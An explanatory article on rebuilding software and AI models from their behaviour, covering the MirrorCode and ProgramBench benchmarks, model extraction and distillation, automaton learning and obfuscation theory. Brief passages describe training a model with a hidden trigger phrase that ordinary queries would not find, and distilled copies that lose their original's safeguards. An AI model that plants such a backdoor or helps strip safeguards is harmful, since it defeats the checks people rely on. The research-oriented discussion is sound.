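# Rebuilding AI systems from their behavior: specifications, query access and the value of guarding model weights

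## What does it mean to rebuild a system from its specification?

Rebuilding a system from its specification means making a new system that behaves like an existing one, using a description of its behavior but without access to its internals. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a 2026 set of such tasks for AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The model could run gotree and read its documentation but could not see its code. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for date annotations.

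AI models can also be partly rebuilt from their behavior. A company can send a rival's model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and the result may do much of what the rival's product does. The owner of a commercial model or program typically keeps the internals private and sells access to the behavior. The value of that privacy depends on how much of the system an outsider can recover from its behavior.

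### Code, weights and specifications

Suppose someone types 03/04/2025 into a small date-conversion tool and it prints "Tuesday, 4 March 2025". A programmer wrote the tool's *source code*, the instructions in a programming language that people can read and edit. Users may never see this code, because the vendor can ship the program in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read, or keep it on the vendor's own computers and offer an *API* (application programming interface), through which other programs send inputs and receive outputs.

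Now suppose a neural network does the same job and can handle dates however people write them. Training produced its behavior by adjusting a large collection of numbers until the outputs were right, without anyone writing down the rules. These numbers are called *weights*. The model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the network combines them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a model closed-weight if outsiders can reach it only through an API or a similar interface.

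A *specification* is anything that defines what a system should do. It can be a set of tests, a scoring rubric or a working original, though engineers often reserve the word for a formal document. Epoch AI treats the original program, its documentation and some example tests together as one precise specification. A *test suite* is a collection of inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program must give. If the builder of a new date tool has every pair in the suite, the tool can get a full score by looking up each answer in a stored table, even if it cannot convert any other date. Examiners guard against this with *held-out tests*, which the builder never sees and which are used only for scoring. On average, 34% of the tests in MirrorCode are held out.

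An *oracle* is a working system that returns the correct output for any input one chooses. When the original program is the oracle, its output counts as correct by definition, even where the program has bugs.

Programmers were rebuilding software from its behavior long before AI agents could. In a *clean-room reimplementation*, one group examines the original and writes a description of what it does, and a second group that has not seen the original code writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method to make and sell its own version of the IBM PC's BIOS, the computer's built-in start-up software. An AI agent may not meet the second group's requirement when the original is open source, because its training data may have included the code. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot rule out that memorization helped produce its own results.

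Machine learning has separate terms for much the same activity. *Model extraction* is recovering a model's parameters, or a working substitute for the model, through queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) by extracting models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML. *Distillation* is training a *student* model on the outputs of a *teacher* model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), although Rich Caruana and collaborators had already used a version of the method. They wanted to compress a large, slow model into one small and fast enough to deploy, and developers routinely distill their own models for the same reason. *Illicit distillation* is distillation from a commercial model without its developer's permission,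 usually through disguised accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse several Chinese companies of it in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which also recognizes distillation itself as a legitimate technique.

### What each level of access reveals

Someone who wants to rebuild the date tool may have very little information about it, or nearly all of it. Documentation usually provides the least. Suppose the manual states only that the tool converts dates written with slashes. A programmer could follow the manual exactly and still get the tool wrong, because an American reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March and a European usually reads it as 3 April. One example test, with "Tuesday, 4 March 2025" as the expected output, would establish the order of day and month, but not how the tool handles 03/04/45, which could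 be in 1945 or 2045.

With an oracle, the builder can send inputs to the tool and see its outputs, but not the code or weights inside. This is called *black-box access*, or query access. If the tool puts two-digit years below some cutoff in this century and the rest in the last, the builder can find the cutoff with seven well-chosen inputs, because each one halves the remaining range. But a builder who has no reason to type 02/29/1900, a date that did not exist, will not learn what the tool prints for it.

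The date tool prints its whole result, but a model generally computes more than it prints, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer before choosing one. Given 03/04/2025 with no context, the neural version of the tool might put 0.8 on 4 March, 0.19 on 3 April and the rest on less likely readings. An API that returns these probabilities, rather than only the top answer, reveals the model's uncertainty and how it handles ambiguous dates in general. Hinton and colleagues illustrated this with an image classifier. Such a model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it gives that mistake a far higher probability than mistaking the BMW for a carrot. These relative probabilities reveal a lot about how the model generalizes.

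They also measured the benefit on images of handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's evened-out probabilities, close to the larger network's own 67. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no other protection against overfitting. Confidence values also help attackers. Tramèr and colleagues could still extract models when the service returned only labels, but they needed up to 100 times more queries against some types of model. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) grade an API by how much of the model's output it returns, from the label alone, through scores for one, several or all of the labels, up to the *logits*, the raw numbers from which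 the model computes its probabilities.

Many current models also write intermediate text as they work through a task. For the ambiguous date, a model might write in this *reasoning trace* that the letter carries an American phone number, so the month comes first. A student model can learn more from the trace than from the final date alone, because the trace shows a procedure that applies to other letters. For this reason, distillers seek out traces and developers hide them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's Claude models return a reference to their raw reasoning instead of the text.

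It is debatable whether reasoning traces reveal more than probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow for reasoning traces within black-box access and put log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) one level deeper, in what they call grey-box access. They point out that log-probabilities may let someone work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Their order is probably right for someone interested in a model's internals, but traces may well be more useful to someone training a student model.

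*White-box access*, the most complete kind, is access to the source code or the weights themselves. Anyone who has these files can copy them perfectly, so they don't need to rebuild the system. They can also inspect and modify it, which for a model includes training it further.

### Three kinds of copy

People who ask whether a copy is as good as the original may have quite different things in mind. Jagielski and colleagues separated them. Write O for the original, C for the copy and x for an input:

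- **Task accuracy** is the share of inputs on which C(x) is the right answer. The original does not appear in this definition, and a copy can beat it.
- **Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which C(x) = O(x), whether the original's answer is right or wrong.
- **Functional equivalence** holds when C(x) = O(x) for every possible input.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ only if the original system makes errors, so we give the date tool a well-known bug. The early spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft built the same error into Excel for compatibility and has left it there. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that correcting the error would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, while leaving it only makes weekdays wrong for dates before 1 March 1900. LibreOffice's free spreadsheet, Calc, doesn't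 have the error, and its dates before that day differ from Excel's.

Give the date tool the same fault, along with an odd response to a blank line, and the three copies come apart:

| Input | Original | Copy that does the task | Copy with high fidelity | Functionally identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2025 | Tuesday, 4 March 2025 | Tuesday, 4 March 2025 | Tuesday, 4 March 2025 | Tuesday, 4 March 2025 |
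| 01/01/1900 | Sunday, 1 January 1900 | Monday, 1 January 1900 | Sunday, 1 January 1900 | Sunday, 1 January 1900 |
| 02/29/1900 | Wednesday, 29 February 1900 | Error: no such date | Wednesday, 29 February 1900 | Wednesday, 29 February 1900 |
| (blank line) | Saturday, 0 January 1900 | Error: no date given | Error: no date given | Saturday, 0 January 1900 |

A fidelity figure depends on the inputs used to measure it. The copy that merely does the task agrees with the original on every invoice in a file from 2025, but on no entry in a register of births from January 1900. Jagielski and colleagues observed the same dependence in trained networks. They labeled pictures of clothing with one network and trained others on those labels, in some runs fixing even the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies still agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of ordinary test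 pictures and at most 65.7% of inputs made of random noise. These were small classifiers, so the percentages should not be applied to today's language models. Still, one would expect the same pattern more widely, with training on answers giving a close copy where the builder has data and a looser one elsewhere.

Whether a copy needs accuracy or fidelity depends on what it is for. A competitor who wants to sell date conversion needs accuracy and would prefer a copy without the bug. A bank that has run the old tool inside its accounts for twenty years may need fidelity, because other programs now rely on the wrong answers. MirrorCode also requires fidelity, since a rebuilt program must reproduce the original's output exactly. Fidelity matters to attackers too, because someone who wants to slip an input past a rival's model can practice on a copy, and the practice transfers better the more closely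 the copy shares the original's mistakes.

Functional equivalence is much harder to reach, and hard even to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, even for someone who has both sets of weights. Functional equivalence is also the most that anyone can achieve from queries alone, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behavior as the original. In a common type of network, for example, one can double the weights and bias feeding into a neuron and halve the weights leading out of it without changing the network's behavior. A programmer can likewise rename every variable in the date tool without changing its output. A copier who wants a working system has no reason to care which of the equivalent sets of weights they get.

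### Why lock up the code or the weights?

Companies that guard their models also sell access to them. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it gives outsiders its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Seven years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out the tension in such arrangements between keeping a model confidential and opening its query interface to anyone who pays. Hinton and colleagues wrote that people tend to identify the knowledge in a trained model with its parameter values, but that one can also see it as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, every API customer is buying samples of the model's knowledge. If outsiders can copy useful behavior through the API, what does locking up the code or the weights protect?

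A developer pays for training up front and earns the money back in fees, so a rival who gets a good substitute for less than the original cost can undercut those fees. Developers of ordinary software face the same pressure. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would take between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, while the AI model's run cost $251.

Copying a model also creates safety risks, because the copy may lack the original's *safeguards*. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. Filters and account checks work only while the model stays on the developer's servers, and a thief with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. Distillation may produce a similarly unprotected copy without any theft. Anthropic reports that its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled copy, and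 that such a copy can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges used to train it contain little on those subjects. The second claim matters more, because it would mean that filtering out dangerous questions does not keep dangerous abilities from spreading. It rests on Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, so it needs independent support.

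A rival with the know-how behind a model could also train a comparable one without stealing any files or querying the original. A later RAND report observes that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas this know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in conversation.

How closely a distilled copy can match the original model affects where developers and governments should put their effort. If copies fall well short, strong security around the weights limits how many people have the most dangerous abilities, at least for a time. If copies come close, others could reproduce those abilities without stealing the weights, and monitoring who queries the model would be more urgent than securing the weights.

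## How much can queries and tests reveal about a hidden program?

The theory of rebuilding a program from its behavior dates back to at least 1956, when the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal *states*. Each input moves the machine to a new state or leaves it where it was, and the experimenter sees an output that depends only on the current state. A turnstile works this way, with the states "locked" and "unlocked" and the inputs "coin" and "push". The experimenter chooses the inputs, watches the outputs and tries to work out which states the machine has and how each input changes them.

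Moore proved that no finite experiment can, by itself, identify a hidden machine. For any outcome, some other machine would have produced the same outcome but behaves differently on inputs the experimenter did not try. For example, a turnstile with a hidden counter that jams it after the thousandth coin will seem normal in every experiment that uses fewer coins. The same is true of ordinary programs. Given any program and a list of tests it passes, a programmer can choose an input that is not on the list and add a line that changes the output for that input alone. The altered program passes the same tests, so tests can single out one program only if they cover every possible input.

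Moore showed that a finite experiment is enough to identify a machine if the experimenter already knows a limit on its number of states and knows that it can get from any state to any other. The experiment may have to be extremely long, and it can't detect differences that never affect the machine's outputs.

Experiments can also destroy evidence. Moore described a machine in which some experiment could tell any two states apart, but no single run could always establish which state the machine had started in, because an input that distinguished some starting states made it impossible to distinguish others. A tester with several identical copies of the machine can avoid this problem by running a different experiment on each. If a program starts afresh on every run, each run serves as a new copy.

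### Learning a small machine by hand

Moore's results do not show how to choose the inputs efficiently. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives an efficient method, the L* algorithm, for machines that read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it. L* uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* submits one string and returns whether the hidden machine accepts it. An *equivalence query* submits a complete guess at the machine and returns either confirmation that the guess is right or a *counterexample*, a string on which the guess and the hidden machine give different results. Anyone with black-box access can make membership queries by running the program, but equivalence queries need help from someone who already knows the machine.

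Suppose the hidden machine reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those with an even number of a's. It needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", but L* starts with only the alphabet. L* first queries the empty string, a and b. The machine accepts the empty string and b, since both have zero a's and zero is even, and rejects a. L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until some answer separates them. The answers for a and the empty string differ, so a must lead to a second state. L* then queries aa and ab to find where each symbol leads from that state.

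| String | Accepted? | What L* infers |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | This is the starting state, "state 1" |
| a | no | From state 1, a leads to a new state, "state 2" |
| b | yes | From state 1, b leads back to state 1 |
| aa | yes | From state 2, a leads to state 1 |
| ab | no | From state 2, b leads back to state 2 |

Every move now ends in a known state, a condition called *closedness*, so L* can build a complete guess at the machine. It submits this guess as an equivalence query, and the answer is yes. The run took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

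L* needed no counterexample in that example. *Review of Automaton Learning Algorithms with Polynomial Complexity* (2024) works through a slightly harder machine, which in effect also rejects strings with no a's. (It uses 0 and 1 in place of a and b.) The first three answers are all "no", so L* guesses a one-state machine that rejects everything. The counterexample is aa. Once aa is in the table, L* can no longer treat the empty string and a as the same state, because adding an a to each gives a, which the machine rejects, and aa, which it accepts. L* therefore starts recording whether the machine accepts each string in the table with an a added. It finds the correct three-state machine after eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. Without the counterexample, L* would have stopped at its first guess, which fit everything it had observed.

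L* is efficient as long as someone supplies counterexamples. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the guess, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries to learn a machine with n states. Its running time grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives the first computer-checked proof that L* is correct. The proof shows that genuine counterexamples are enough to guarantee that L* stops and that its answer has no more states than the smallest correct machine. For the answer to be correct, the reply "your guess is right" must also be reliable. If the counterexamples are genuine but that reply is unreliable, L* can therefore go wrong only by ending up with too few states, so that the copy treats as the same some situations that the original treats differently.

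Researchers have used this kind of learning on real software. Mascherbauer and Aichernig cite work in which learned models exposed security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and violations of the relevant standards in software for SSH and MQTT, two other network protocols. No one could answer equivalence queries about these programs. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains that with a real black box, membership queries become test runs and systematic testing replaces equivalence queries.

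### What a run of passed tests proves

Random tests can also take the place of equivalence queries, if one accepts a copy that is probably almost right. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives the argument. Suppose the copy is wrong on a share e of the inputs that turn up in use. It passes one random test with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). For a copy this bad to pass all n tests with probability no greater than d, it is enough that

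n ≥ ln(1/d) / e

For an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, e is 0.001 and d is 0.05. Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the copy has to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only increases this to about 6,900 tests, but making the error rate ten times lower multiplies the number of tests by ten.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A copy that is wrong on at least 0.1% of inputs would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that a particular copy is good also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

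The size of the program does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 passes are as informative about a large accounting system as about the date tool. But the tests must be drawn independently from the inputs users will send, and the builder must not have used them to make the copy. Repeated attempts also weaken the result, since each new version is another chance to pass by luck. Angluin's procedure compensates by drawing more tests for each new guess. At an error rate of 0.1%, if the allowed chance of failure halves each time, each attempt needs about 700 more tests than the one before.

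Even when all these conditions hold, the bound does not guarantee that the copy handles any particular rare input correctly. Suppose users of the date tool enter 02/29/1900 once in a million times. Three thousand random tests have about a 0.3% chance of including it, so a copy that gets only this date wrong will almost certainly pass. The bound still holds, because the copy's error rate is far below 0.1%. But the bound counts every mistake equally, and this one could be serious for a firm with old pension records. Like a fidelity figure, the bound also applies only to the mix of inputs that the tests sample, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who looks for inputs on which the copy and the original differ.

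### A branch that opens only with a key

A programmer can make a program's rare behavior practically impossible to find by querying it. Suppose a program behaves normally on every input except one 64-bit number, which triggers a hidden branch. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and the search would take half that on average.

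Even a cleverer search can need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find a hidden key of n bits. Angluin proves this by imagining an opponent who has not yet chosen the key and answers "no" to every key tried while at least two remain possible. These answers are always consistent with some key, and each eliminates only one of the 2ⁿ keys.

The hidden branch can be simple. A machine that accepts exactly one string of n symbols needs only n + 2 states, so 66 states are enough for a 64-bit key. L* would find this key almost at once if it had equivalence queries. Its first guess would be a machine that rejects everything, and the only counterexample to that guess is the key. The search takes so long because nobody outside can get an equivalence query answered.

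Someone with the source code might find the comparison with the key in minutes. Maintenance passwords and deliberate backdoors work like this. The programmer can hide the key by storing only its cryptographic hash, a value that is easy to compute from the key but very hard to reverse. Someone reading the code would then see that it has a locked branch but not what opens it.

### What hiding the code can protect

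Could a programmer do the same for a whole program, and publish code that anyone can run but nobody can learn from? In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) made this question precise by defining an *obfuscator*, which turns a program into another that computes the same function and isn't much larger or slower. Ideally, the new program would be a *virtual black box*, meaning that anything one can efficiently compute from its code could also be efficiently computed by querying the original.

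Under this definition, even perfect obfuscation can hide only what queries don't reveal, because anyone who holds the obfuscated program can run it. Barak and colleagues point out that if a few queries are enough to learn the function exactly, having the program is no different from having query access. The machine that checks for an even number of a's is close to this case. Hiding its code protects nothing from someone who knows it has at most two states, because they can work out the whole machine from a handful of test runs.

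The main result of "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" is that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. The proof uses a pair of programs. Program C returns a secret string β when given another secret string α, and returns zeros for any other input. Program D takes a program's code as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. If C had been a dummy that always returns zeros, D would have returned 0, so the code reveals whether C is real.

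Someone with only query access has no code for C to feed to D. To tell C from the dummy, they would have to guess a secret string, and their chance of guessing it shrinks exponentially with its length. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one and extend the result to obfuscators that preserve the program's behavior only approximately. They call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the proof leaves open whether some useful kinds of program can be hidden. It also does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation, two of which they suggest.

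A company that keeps its program on its own servers avoids this problem. Its customers never get any code, scrambled or not, so they have only a black box, apart from leaks such as response times. But this secrecy protects only what customers can't learn from queries, which may still be very valuable. Barak and colleagues imagine someone who discovers a faster way to factor large numbers and wants to sell programs that use it without revealing the method. Seeing the factors of many numbers would probably not help a customer much, since anyone can produce such examples by multiplying primes. By contrast, hiding the date tool's code does little to protect its rule for two-digit years, because the rule takes seven queries to find.

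Part of this argument also applies to neural networks. A trained model is a program, so guarding its weights cannot keep secret anything that customers can efficiently learn by querying it. A developer could also give a model a hidden key by training it to behave differently when it sees a certain long random phrase, and ordinary questions would be very unlikely to reveal this behavior.

The theory does not establish how much of a language model's ability someone can copy through queries. The impossibility proof concerns functions built for the proof, and L* learns small machines exactly, whereas a copy of a language model can be wrong in many places and still be useful. The theory also deals only with what someone can compute or find out, and a thief who has the weights may be more interested in training the model further.

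### Why real programs are easier than the worst case

All values of the hidden key are equally likely, and each failed attempt rules out very few of them. Most of what real programs do is easier to discover, because programmers reuse libraries, follow published standards and copy one another's habits. Someone who knows many programs can therefore rule out most possibilities before the first query.

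If a solver can list N candidate programs and each query eliminates half of those left, about log₂ N queries are enough, or 20 for a million candidates. Angluin shows how to do this with equivalence queries. The solver submits a guess that answers every input the way most of the remaining candidates would, so any counterexample refutes at least half of them. With test runs alone, the solver has to find inputs on which the candidates disagree. No input divides the candidates for the key evenly, but there are often inputs that do so for an ordinary program. A printed result can also separate the candidates into many groups at once, while a yes or no separates them into only two.

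Prior knowledge also reduces the number of random tests a solver needs. The 3,000 passes above were for a finished copy and tests that its builder had not used. Suppose instead that the solver picks, from N candidates, one that fits all the tests. Each bad candidate could have passed by luck, so the chance that at least one did is up to N times as large, and the requirement becomes

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e

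With the same error rate and confidence, a solver choosing among a million candidates needs at most about 17,000 tests. If specifying the program takes 1,000 independent yes-or-no choices, so that N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the upper limit is about 696,000. Real solvers may need far fewer. Both figures assume that the right program is among the candidates.

Knowledge of other programs matters most for rare inputs, because it suggests which ones to try. A builder who has read about the leap-year bug in Lotus 1-2-3 might well try 02/29/1900 among the first ten inputs to the date tool. If the tool prints "Wednesday, 29 February 1900", the builder can guess that the weekdays for January 1900 are also wrong and confirm it with a second query. Those two queries would reveal errors that 3,000 random tests would probably miss.

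The same knowledge can mislead a builder who relies on it without checking. Someone who assumes that the tool follows the real calendar will write a copy that does, and won't notice the mistake unless a test includes an affected date. Such knowledge therefore helps most where a program is conventional, and much less with quirks that appear in no other program or document. For those quirks, the worst-case results are a better guide.

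Training on a lot of public code gives an AI model this kind of knowledge about many programs, so its score on a rebuilding task reflects both its training and its queries. The formulas can't separate the two, because nobody can list the candidate programs that training has, in effect, already ruled out.

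## How well does AI rebuild software it can only run and test?

MirrorCode and ProgramBench, two collections of tasks from 2026, measure how well AI models rebuild programs that they can run but not read. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode and none of the 200 in ProgramBench. Both required the copy to pass every test, and in both the model worked as an *agent*, meaning it ran commands, read the results and chose its next step without human help. But the agents in MirrorCode could see most of the tests and spend far more on each attempt.

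### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research group, developed MirrorCode with METR, which evaluates what AI models can do. The 25 target programs all run from the command line, where the user types a command and the program prints text. They include Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression.

The agent works in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access. It has the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run with any arguments but cannot open. It writes its own version in an assigned programming language and can use a scoring tool to check it against the example tests any number of times. After the agent submits, Epoch AI copies the code to a second sandbox that does not contain the original, so the agent cannot pass by submitting a thin wrapper that hands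 every command to the original. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the copy's normal output and error messages must both match the original's exactly. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, to catch copies that merely look up stored answers. Epoch AI also told some agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect copy, and four more had a copy that passed over 99% of the tests, according to results from the benchmark's developers quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). The models struggled most with ruff, which checks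 and formats Python code. They also did badly on part of a mathematics package and on a library that authenticates email. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The gotree copy that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests is one of the near misses. Gotree has more than 40 commands, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt it in several programming languages for $100 to $400. The developers describe these copies as successful, which may explain why reports on the largest programs seem to conflict. The Decoder writes that no model solved any of them, while Clark quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both can be true if the Pkl copy, like the gotree copy, was nearly perfect.

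The number of lines of code is a poor guide to how hard a program is to rebuild. One target has 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Presumably most of that code belongs to other parts of the toolkit the program comes from.

One attempt at a very large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. If no model solved any of the largest tasks, that attempt must have failed too. It would exceed the seven-day limit on Epoch AI's current leaderboard, which also limits each attempt to 10 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses two languages for each of the other 15 programs, generally Go and Ada. Ada is much less common, so models have been trained on less of it. Scores on the leaderboard are therefore not comparable with the launch scores.

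It is also unclear how well people would do. Epoch AI's figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is an estimate of how long an engineer would take. One engineer who tried some MirrorCode tasks by hand recalls never getting a full score. The engineer found it especially frustrating to reproduce the original programs' bugs, because matching their wrong values meant spoiling a sensible design.

### ProgramBench

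*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes the visible tests. Its 200 tasks come from open-source projects, ranging from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median project has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. The agent gets the documentation and the original program, which it can run but not read, and may rebuild the program in any programming language. It has no internet access and never learns how its version scores.

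Another agent, which could read the source code, wrote the tests. It ran the original program on varied inputs, a technique known as *fuzzing*, and recorded the results. It also tracked which lines of the source code its tests reached, and wrote new tests to reach the others. The team then discarded tests that the original did not pass consistently and tests that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

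None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried in May 2026 fully solved a task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). The models did better on simple command-line tools than on systems like FFmpeg and PHP, and largely the same programs were hard for all of them.

Newer models soon improved on this. On the ProgramBench (2026) leaderboard for 11 May, GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program and reached the 95% mark on 13.5% of the programs. Lieret (2026) added in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that the model had solved that program at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Claude Fable 5.1 later appears to have fully solved 7% of the programs (14 of 200) and ranked third among 66 models, based on Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

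In May, GPT-5.5 came close to solving many more programs than it fully solved, as one would expect from simple probability. If a copy has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 770 is 0.99⁷⁷⁰, or about 0.04%. At 99.9% per test, the chance rises to 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, because one bug can break many related tests, so real failures come in clusters. Still, a small improvement in a copy can greatly increase its chance of passing every test.

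Safeguards have made some scores hard to interpret. Those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 redirected some evaluators' requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. An early score reported for Fable 5 may therefore reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

### Hidden tests of behavior that nobody would find

Critics objected that ProgramBench could not be fully solved, because some hidden tests check behavior that a rebuilder has no reason to look for. The agent that wrote the tests could find an obscure feature by reading the source code, while the agent rebuilding the program has to think of trying it. In the extreme case, a test could depend on something like the 64-bit key described earlier.

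The critics' main example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. They report that its hidden tests use two subcommands missing from the supplied documentation. One finds runs of a repeated letter, and the other counts short subsequences.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection in their paper. They point out that the rebuilding agent can discover any behavior in the tests by running the same command on the original. They also report an audit of all 200 tasks that found no test using a flag or subcommand missing from the documentation. The critics' report about seqtk contradicts that audit.

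The first part of the answer is weak even if the audit is right, because even a 64-bit key is discoverable by typing the correct number. Fairness depends on whether a competent builder would think to try the input. Documenting every subcommand only partly ensures that they would, since odd behavior can also depend on an unusual file or a combination of options.

The critics have a strong case against the fully solved rate, because a single unfair test makes a perfect score unattainable. The 95% measure is much less vulnerable, since a copy of a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still reach the mark. A related complaint is that the published test files include tests the original program fails, but this matters less because the scoring ignores those tests.

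Vetto tried to repair the design with *ProgramBench Vetted*, which has 50 tasks on the same premise and extra checks for fairness, duplicate tests and opportunities to cheat. MirrorCode's developers also say they made sure the available information was enough to solve each task.

### How much do visible tests help?

A failing visible test, like a counterexample in Angluin's L* algorithm, gives the agent an input on which its program and the original differ. Without such tests, the agent has to find these inputs by running both programs itself. Because it can do this at any time, visible tests provide no information that it couldn't get from the original, but they save it from having to guess which inputs matter.

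An agent with tests to run can also see that it has not finished. In ProgramBench, agents stopped voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, although they had up to six hours and 1,000 steps. Runs cost an average of $3.81 per program with Opus 4.7, and 33 cents with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, which took about 16 model calls. Yang and colleagues infer that the limits did not hold the models back. This is probably right for these runs, but an agent that knew it was failing 200 tests might have used much more of the time and steps available.

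It is tempting to credit visible tests with the whole difference between 56% and zero. The two designs differ in too many other ways for that:

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25, with checks that each task was feasible | 200, collected by a largely automatic process |
| Tests the agent could see | About 66% | None |
| Where the tests came from | The originals' own tests, real data and AI-assisted generation | An agent that could read the source code |
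| Language of the copy | Assigned | The agent's choice |
| Limit on each attempt | 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Tasks Opus 4.7 fully solved | 56% | 0% |

MirrorCode and ProgramBench also used different *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools. MirrorCode's scaffold condensed earlier work when it no longer fit in the model's working memory, which allowed very long attempts. ProgramBench used a deliberately minimal one.

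The hidden tests also measure somewhat different things. MirrorCode's hidden tests come from the same collection as its visible ones, so a copy that passes all the visible tests probably has most of the features that the hidden ones check. In ProgramBench, the agent has to discover the tested features without seeing any tests. ProgramBench is therefore a closer match for an outsider who has a rival's program and manual but not its tests, while MirrorCode is a better guide if the outsider also has the tests.

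A clean comparison would give the same agent the same programs and budget, and show it the tests in only half of its attempts. Until someone runs that comparison, it is reasonable to think visible tests help a lot, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### A C compiler with an existing compiler as oracle

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents much richer feedback. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. The goal was for it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

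Ordinary test suites were enough for much of the work, but the kernel was one large test. If it failed to start, the agents could not tell which of its many files their compiler had translated wrongly. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle. A test program compiled a random selection of most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agents could move some of those files to GCC and try again until they isolated the problem. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

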